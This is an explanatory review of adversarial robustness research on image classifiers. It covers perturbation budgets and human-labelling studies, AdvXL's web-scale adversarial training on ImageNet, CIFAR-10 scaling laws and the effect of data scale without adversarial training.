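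The existence of a perfect classifier is a very weak condition. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the closest pair with different labels was 0.098 (25/255) apart, so the same theorem guarantees a perfect classifier at 8/255 even for these labels, which nobody could learn to predict on new images. The average distance to the nearest image with a different label was almost the same for random labels as for real ones (0.476 and 0.479 in the training set), which suggests that these distances mostly reflect how much any two photographs differ.

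The argument also has a more direct gap, because the measurements cover only images in the dataset, while an attacker creates new ones. A perturbed frog image may be far from every deer photograph in CIFAR-10 and still look like a deer to a person. The separation shows that the dataset's own labels do not conflict at 16/255, but not that the original label is still right everywhere within that distance.

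### Models that ignore real changes

A network can be too robust. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied perturbations that change the label people give an input but not the network's prediction. A network that misses such changes is excessively invariant, which is the opposite fault to being fooled by noise.

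They argue that no single budget can prevent both faults, because pixel distance does not measure how much an image's meaning has changed. In one ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network required to give the same answer for every perturbation of that length must ignore the pineapple, but without that requirement it may react to the noise. A distance measure that always agreed with people would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

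Their experiments used MNIST, the only dataset on which networks resisted large perturbations at the time. An algorithm altered 100 digits at each ℓ∞ budget, using the nearest digits of other classes as a guide. One of the researchers also altered 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.4, the algorithm succeeded on 37% of the digits and the manual alterations on 88%. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

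One tested network was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm altered at this budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on digits that people now read differently.

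An undefended network did better than PGD-trained ones on these images. When the algorithm succeeded in changing people's label with an alteration at 0.3, the undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network with PGD training at 0.3 never did. Results got worse as the training budget grew. Random rotations and shifts during training helped, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

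Excessive invariance does not show up in test accuracy because the test set contains few or no such in-between images. A network can fit the training data at an excessive budget only if training images with different labels are far enough apart. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured therefore also makes excessive invariance possible, so the two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

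MNIST doesn't show how often this happens in photographs, because its perturbations of 0.3 and 0.4 are large, roughly 77/255 and 102/255. For larger images, Tramèr and colleagues give only examples from other work. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is a valid ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, an earlier study found that perturbations of 25/255 could reliably fool human labellers.

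### Experiments with people on ImageNet images

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo made the best measurements on ImageNet photographs in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They altered photographs with PGD to fool ResNet-50 networks, some ordinary and some adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 or 10. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab. These categories differ much more than two breeds of dog do, so a changed answer means a large change in what someone saw.

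Perturbations made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people at ℓ2 budgets up to 30. When the perturbations were made with the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers at a budget of 30 no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category within the same budget had no such effect, so the size of the perturbation was not enough by itself.

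The disruption changed little when people saw the images for between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time probably doesn't explain it. But perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second network of the same kind. So over a range of budgets, the network often fails while people mostly still see the original category, and those failures are genuine errors.

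An ℓ2 budget of 30 is somewhat above 24.3, the ℓ2 length of the largest perturbation that fits within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. An ℓ2 attacker can also concentrate the changes on the object, which the ℓ∞ limit prevents. Gaziv and colleagues also tried ℓ∞ perturbations, and the effects looked comparable by eye. Networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget were significantly less effective at steering people towards a chosen category. Some attacks on robust ImageNet networks at 16/255 therefore seem likely to change what people see, but the experiment did not measure how many. The accuracies of 6% to 8% in untargeted tests at that budget must partly reflect images that people would also relabel, but nobody has counted those images.

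A later study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks categorize images as people do. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The four networks matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

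The results near 50% are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because the average over all four networks has to be 50%. On every picture the two networks give opposite answers, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them. A single network could still have scored far above the rest, but none did. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

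This finding does not contradict Gaziv and colleagues, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs. A robust network's gradients can point towards changes that people recognise even if its boundary between two classes differs from theirs. But the finding does raise a problem for oracle-aligned training, which uses the network's own prediction on a heavily altered image in place of a person's. The four networks used to make the pictures were trained at a budget of only 4/255, and the study leaves open whether training at other budgets would bring a network's judgements closer to people's.

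## Robustness at 4/255 and 8/255 with larger models and more data

After 2019, an untargeted attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 became the usual ImageNet test, and Singh and colleagues call 4/255 the standard radius. Perturbations that change an image's true label are much less of a concern at 4/255 than at 16/255. Robust accuracy at 4/255 has since risen a great deal. Fewer results are available at 8/255, and robust accuracy there is much lower.

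### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2023

In 2019, Qin and colleagues measured 39.7% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a 152-layer ResNet trained with 30-step PGD. By 2023, the best networks trained only on ImageNet had robust accuracy close to 60%. The later rows of the table come from comparisons by Singh and colleagues and by Wang, Li and colleagues in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.

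| Year | Model | Clean | Robust, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | ResNet-152, PGD training | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 2019 | ResNet-152, local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | ViT-B, 300 epochs | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% |

Qin and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on the first 1,000 validation images. The other figures come from AutoAttack on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. AutoAttack is probably stronger, so the true rise since 2019 may be slightly more than 20 points.

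Much of the improvement did not require larger networks. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, a newer design and a better training recipe raised robust accuracy from 33.2% for a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights to 49.5% for their ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem and 29 million weights. Tripling the size of the ConvNeXt added another 6.7 points. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, the source of the last two rows, going from the base to the large version roughly doubled the number of weights and added 2.7 points for ConvNeXt and 3.4 for Swin.

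Gaps of a point or two between papers mean little, because the choice of test images can change accuracy by more than that. On a random sample of 1,000 validation images, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for the same Swin-L and 60.1% for the ConvNeXt-L. These figures are 2.7 and 1.6 points higher than the models' results on the RobustBench images.

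### How AdvXL cuts the cost of each image

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training would keep improving with far more images, as ordinary training does. Cost was the obstacle. They estimate that training on 5 billion images at full resolution with strong attacks would take about 250 times as much computation as the best earlier ImageNet run. Their method, AdvXL, needs about 12 times as much. It has two stages:

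1. A long pre-training stage uses images shrunk to 112×112 pixels and a one-step PGD attack.
2. A much shorter fine-tuning stage uses images of 224×224 pixels and a three-step attack.

A vision transformer with 16×16 patches divides a full-size image into 196 patches and a shrunken one into 49, so each pass on the shrunken image takes about a quarter of the computation. The one-step attack also cuts the number of passes from four to two. Training on an image in the first stage therefore takes about an eighth as much computation as in the second.

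Wang and colleagues tested these choices with a ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone, measuring robust accuracy under a 20-step untargeted white-box PGD attack at 4/255. They first compared ways to give the network less to process in the first stage, then put every network in the table through the same full-resolution second stage.

| First-stage input | First-stage compute | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
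| Full 224×224 image | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160×160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112×112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96×96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block of patches, a quarter of the image | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random patches, a quarter of the image | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking images worked better than discarding patches for the same amount of compute, presumably because a small image still shows the whole object. Shrinking them to 112×112 reduced compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points.

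The number of attack steps in the first stage made almost no difference to final robustness, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps. Three steps doubled the computation and lowered clean accuracy from 73.0% to 71.8%. Catastrophic overfitting did not occur, since the network already had 39.3% robust accuracy before the second stage.

The second stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5% and clean accuracy from 68.5% to 73.0%. Most of the improvement came from further training on full-size images rather than from the stronger attack. When the second stage also used a one-step attack, robust accuracy still reached 50.6%, and clean accuracy was 75.0%.

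### Captions in place of labels

Training that takes less compute is only useful at this scale if there are enough images. Images from the web don't come with ImageNet labels, but many have captions. Wang and colleagues used two collections of captioned images, LAION-400M (400 million images) and DataComp-1B (about 1.3 billion).

To learn from captions, they borrowed part of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors. Ordinary CLIP training brings the vector of each image close to the vector of its own caption. AdvXL keeps a trained text encoder frozen and trains a new image encoder on altered images. For image i in a batch, the main part of the loss is

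−log [ exp(hᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(hᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ].

Here hᵢ is the vector of the altered image and tⱼ is the vector of caption j, both scaled to length 1. The learned temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar captions. A second term likewise compares each caption with every image in the batch. The captions in effect replace the list of classes, so the rest of PGD training can stay the same.

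Suppose a batch has two captions, "a dog on a beach" and "a red bus", and τ is 0.05. If the dog photograph's vector has a similarity of 0.30 with the first caption and 0.20 with the second, the formula gives the right caption a probability of 0.88. An attack that changes the similarities to 0.20 and 0.25 reduces that probability to 0.27.

The attacker changes only the image, so the text encoder does not have to be robust. Its size also had little effect on robust accuracy, which was 62.2% or 62.3% for three sizes of text encoder paired with a ViT-L image encoder.

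### What more data and larger models added

The scaling experiments vary the network, the dataset and the length of training. All the networks in the table also trained on 38.4 million full-size images in the second stage. Compute is listed relative to the first row, and robust accuracy is again untargeted accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Data besides ImageNet | Small images seen | Compute | Clean | Robust |
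| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
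| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The ViT-L rows come closest to separating the effect of more data from that of longer training. For the same amount of training, replacing repeated ImageNet images with ImageNet-21K, a more varied set of about 13 million images, added 1.4 points of robust accuracy. Training three times as long added another 2.2 points. Switching to LAION-400M and again tripling the training length added a further 3.9 points, but the runs don't separate the effect of the new images from that of the extra training. Wang and colleagues also found that longer training on ImageNet alone gave diminishing returns.

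A larger network needs more data to be worthwhile. On ImageNet alone, ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L, although it took more than three times the computation. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the gap was 2.2 points. The best architecture also changed with scale. ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than ViT-B when both trained on ImageNet alone, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L was 3.7 points more robust than ConvNeXt-L.

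The largest run used ViT-g, a transformer with about a billion weights. It was trained on 5.12 billion small images from DataComp-1B, about four passes through the dataset, then on 38.4 million images at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, the latter 11.4 points above the 2023 Swin-L. A ViT-H trained on the same schedule reached 69.8% under the attack, so the larger model accounts for only 1.2 points of the gain.

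Part of the gain probably comes from the final stage at 336×336. The ViT-H had 68.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD without that stage, and 69.8% under the stronger AutoAttack with it.

ViT-g was also robust to attacks it had not trained on. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, its accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. This matters because a method that protected against only one kind of attack would be much less useful than its headline accuracy suggests.

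### Doubling the budget to 8/255

Wang and colleagues reported no ℓ∞ results above 4/255. The best evidence at 8/255 comes from Singh and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack at four budgets on their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, which had been trained at 4/255. Accuracy fell from 75.9% on clean images to 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

Accuracy fell by more with each additional 2/255 of perturbation, first by 9.0 points, then by 10.8, 12.3 and 13.4. The decline has to slow before accuracy reaches zero, but these growing losses make the single-digit accuracies at 16/255 less surprising.

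Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the network at the larger budget of 8/255 for 25 epochs, which raised robust accuracy at that budget slightly, to 33.2%, and lowered clean accuracy to 71.7%. They expected a short run to be enough because the network was already partly robust at 8/255.

The table lists the available results. Networks trained at different budgets have separate rows because their weights differ, and a dash means that Singh and colleagues gave no figure. All robust accuracies are for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. "4/255, then 8/255" means the fine-tuning just described; the other networks trained for 8/255 started at that budget.

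| Network | Training budget | Clean | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 65.9% | 33.2% | – |
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 54.9% | – | 19.7% |
| XCiT-S12 | 4/255 | 72.3% | 41.8% | – |
| XCiT-S12 | 8/255 | 63.5% | – | 25.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4/255 | 73.8% | 47.6% | – |
| XCiT-L12 | 8/255 | 69.2% | – | 28.7% |
| ViT-S, conv. stem | 4/255 | 72.6% | 48.1% | – |
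| ViT-S, conv. stem | 4/255, then 8/255 | 67.5% | – | 28.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | 4/255 | 72.7% | 49.5% | – |
| ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | 4/255, then 8/255 | 68.6% | – | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | 4/255 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | 4/255, then 8/255 | 71.7% | – | 33.2% |

For all six architectures, robust accuracy at 8/255 after training for 8/255 is 59% to 60% of robust accuracy at 4/255 after training for 4/255. Better networks have therefore improved robust accuracy by about the same proportion at both budgets. The loss in clean accuracy from training for 8/255 instead of 4/255 has shrunk, from 11 points for the ResNet-50 to about 4 for the ConvNeXts.

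If AdvXL's largest network followed the same pattern, training it for 8/255 would give about 42% robust accuracy. This is only a guess, based on six much smaller networks that weren't trained on web images. A limited search found no ImageNet result for AdvXL at 8/255.

Higher test resolution helps less at 8/255 than at 4/255. For the ConvNeXt-B trained at 4/255, Singh and colleagues found that enlarging the test images from 224×224 to 256×256 raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points at 4/255 and by 0.6 points at 8/255. At 320×320, clean accuracy was still 1.3 points higher than at 224×224 and accuracy at 2/255 was 1.5 points higher, but accuracy at 8/255 was 2.5 points lower. When both the budget and the image are large, the extra pixels seem to help the attacker more than the network.

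In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) connected AdvXL's image encoders to a language model that describes images and answers questions about them, then tested the system with attacks at 8/255. They compared these encoders with CLIP encoders that earlier researchers had made more robust while keeping their outputs close to the original CLIP's. Under strong attacks, the AdvXL versions scored on average 28 points higher on CIDEr, a measure of how well a caption matches human-written ones, and 11.7% higher in question-answering accuracy.

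The AdvXL versions kept a substantial lead at 8/255. This is encouraging, but the scores cannot be converted into ImageNet accuracy. The versions also differed in training as well as in their encoders, because the AdvXL versions went through full multimodal training while the other encoders were inserted into an existing model.

### The leaderboard in 2026 and the cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, compares the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust of the 30 has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. AdvXL's 71.0% is higher, but AdvXL is not on the list, and 29 of the 30 listed models used no training data beyond ImageNet.

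The accuracy ranges in the study's figure captions don't match its tables. The captions give 26–64% for robust accuracy and 50–84% for clean accuracy, while the tables show a highest robust accuracy of 62.1% and imply that clean accuracy runs from 52.9% to 81.5%.

Even the 62.1% may be slightly too high. It comes from a Swin-L whose developers added an operation called MeanSparse after training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MeanSparse appeared to raise a network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. The whole gain disappeared under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, which lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, the figure RobustBench now uses to rank the modified network. A similar test on ImageNet might bring the modified Swin-L back towards the plain one's 59.6%.

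How much clean accuracy robustness costs depends on the comparison. Bunzel uses several references for ordinary ImageNet models:

- The best model on a public leaderboard has 91.0%. The ten most robust models average 77.9%, which is 13.1 points lower.
- The median model on that leaderboard has 82.6%. The most robust models are 4 to 5 points below it.
- The ordinary model with the same architecture as each robust one has a median of 83.1%.

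(A figure of 93.58% in the captions is higher than the best model in the tables, so it cannot be any of these.)

The first comparison overstates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the 91.0% model, CoCa, also benefited from a different design and from image-text data. Matching the architecture is fairer but may understate the loss, because Bunzel used published weights from an older training recipe for many of the ordinary networks, even where a better recipe existed. One robust ImageNet model scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, but the older recipe is a more likely explanation than adversarial training causing no loss of accuracy.

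Clean accuracy has improved along with robustness. The average for robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is above that of the median ordinary model and 7.1 points below that of the best, but AdvXL trained on over a billion extra images. Measuring how much clean accuracy it lost to adversarial training would require training the same network on the same images without attacks, and Wang and colleagues report no such run.

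Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed since then. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, and the human-alignment study still used the 2023 Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L models as examples of highly robust networks. A limited search found no ImageNet figure at 4/255 higher than AdvXL's 71.0%, though one may exist.

### CIFAR-10 and the scaling law

The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 has also stood since 2024, when Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). The network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10.

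This is more than twice the best ImageNet figure at 8/255 in the table above, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and is much easier. Singh and colleagues' 8/255 ConvNeXt-B had a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 33.2% on ImageNet and 58.2% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning.

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to predict how far scale could go. They trained eight sizes of wide ResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. Then they fitted formulas to the resulting test losses, which combined clean and adversarial performance. With perfect synthetic data, the main formula is

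L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. B and E become larger when the synthetic images are imperfect.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to N·D, between network size N and dataset size D. At the optimum, making the network slightly larger and the dataset correspondingly smaller leaves the loss unchanged, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as computation to the power β/(α+β), and the best D as computation to the power α/(α+β).

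For good synthetic data, the fitted optimal network size grew as computation to the power 0.48, and the optimal number of images as computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times the computation, the best choice would therefore be a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. Poor synthetic images help less. For the worst images in the study, a simpler fit gave powers of 0.73 and 0.27, so the same increase would call for a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images.

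These predictions implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network of 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59%. A larger run then set the record of 73.71%.

In the long-range forecast, the fitted loss levels off at a value that corresponds to roughly 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect synthetic data. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. The record run used somewhat more than 10²¹, so the forecast extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes the same type of network and training method. The conclusion that scale alone will not soon take robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far beyond 74% depends much less on the exact ceiling.

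A limited search found no scaling law fitted to adversarial training on ImageNet, though Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing theirs there. Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off in their gains at 5 billion training images, but eight runs that change several things at once are too few to show where the gains would stop.

### Testing the ceiling with people

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions.

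The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the altered images on average, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. If people also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, for example seeing another animal in a picture labelled "horse". The rest were mostly too unclear to recognise. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

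This is evidence against Addepalli and colleagues' view, based on sample images, that all CIFAR-10 perturbations within 8/255 are imperceptible. A strong attack on a very robust network can change what people see even at that budget, so some of the remaining failures on CIFAR-10 should not count as failures.

Still, the match between 90.5% and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Three colleagues are a very small sample. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that they also misjudged 11% to 15% of the originals. Some of their errors therefore came from tiny, blurry photographs and not from the attack. The attack also did not target the people directly, so 90.5% does not measure human robustness in the way that 73.7% measures the network's.

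A list of invalid images would also need updating for each new network, because AutoAttack computes a new alteration for each one. An image that becomes unrecognisable when one network is attacked may stay clear when another is. Even after the correction, the network is 17 points behind people, so invalid images don't explain most of its failures.

### More data without adversarial training

AdvXL's large gains from web images raise the question of whether enough data could make a network robust without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Apart from a few separate fine-tuning experiments, these models had no adversarial training.

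Their attacks were black-box and had no limit on the size of the alteration. They included random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, added objects, blur and noise, and artistic versions of the same subject. The success rate was the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change. Across the 36 models, the fitted average was

success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

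A tenfold increase in data was associated with a success rate about 3 points lower. At that rate, a thousandfold increase, roughly the step from ImageNet to DataComp-1B, would lower it from 36% to 27%.

But models trained on more images also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times the weights lowered it by 12.5. This split is rough because it comes from only 36 models, which differ in many other ways. Data quality also seems to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but were not more robust.

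None of these attacks used a model's gradients, so they are far weaker than PGD within a small budget. A model that is robust to blur and coloured shapes can still fail against a perturbation of 4/255 that an attacker has computed for that model.

Web-scale data improved white-box robustness when the training images were adversarial, and there is little sign that it does so otherwise. The original CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images without adversarial training. When Malik and colleagues attacked a language model that used a standard CLIP encoder, with full access to the weights, its performance fell almost to zero. AdvXL's encoders, which were trained adversarially on the same kind of data with a similar loss, held up much better in the same tests.
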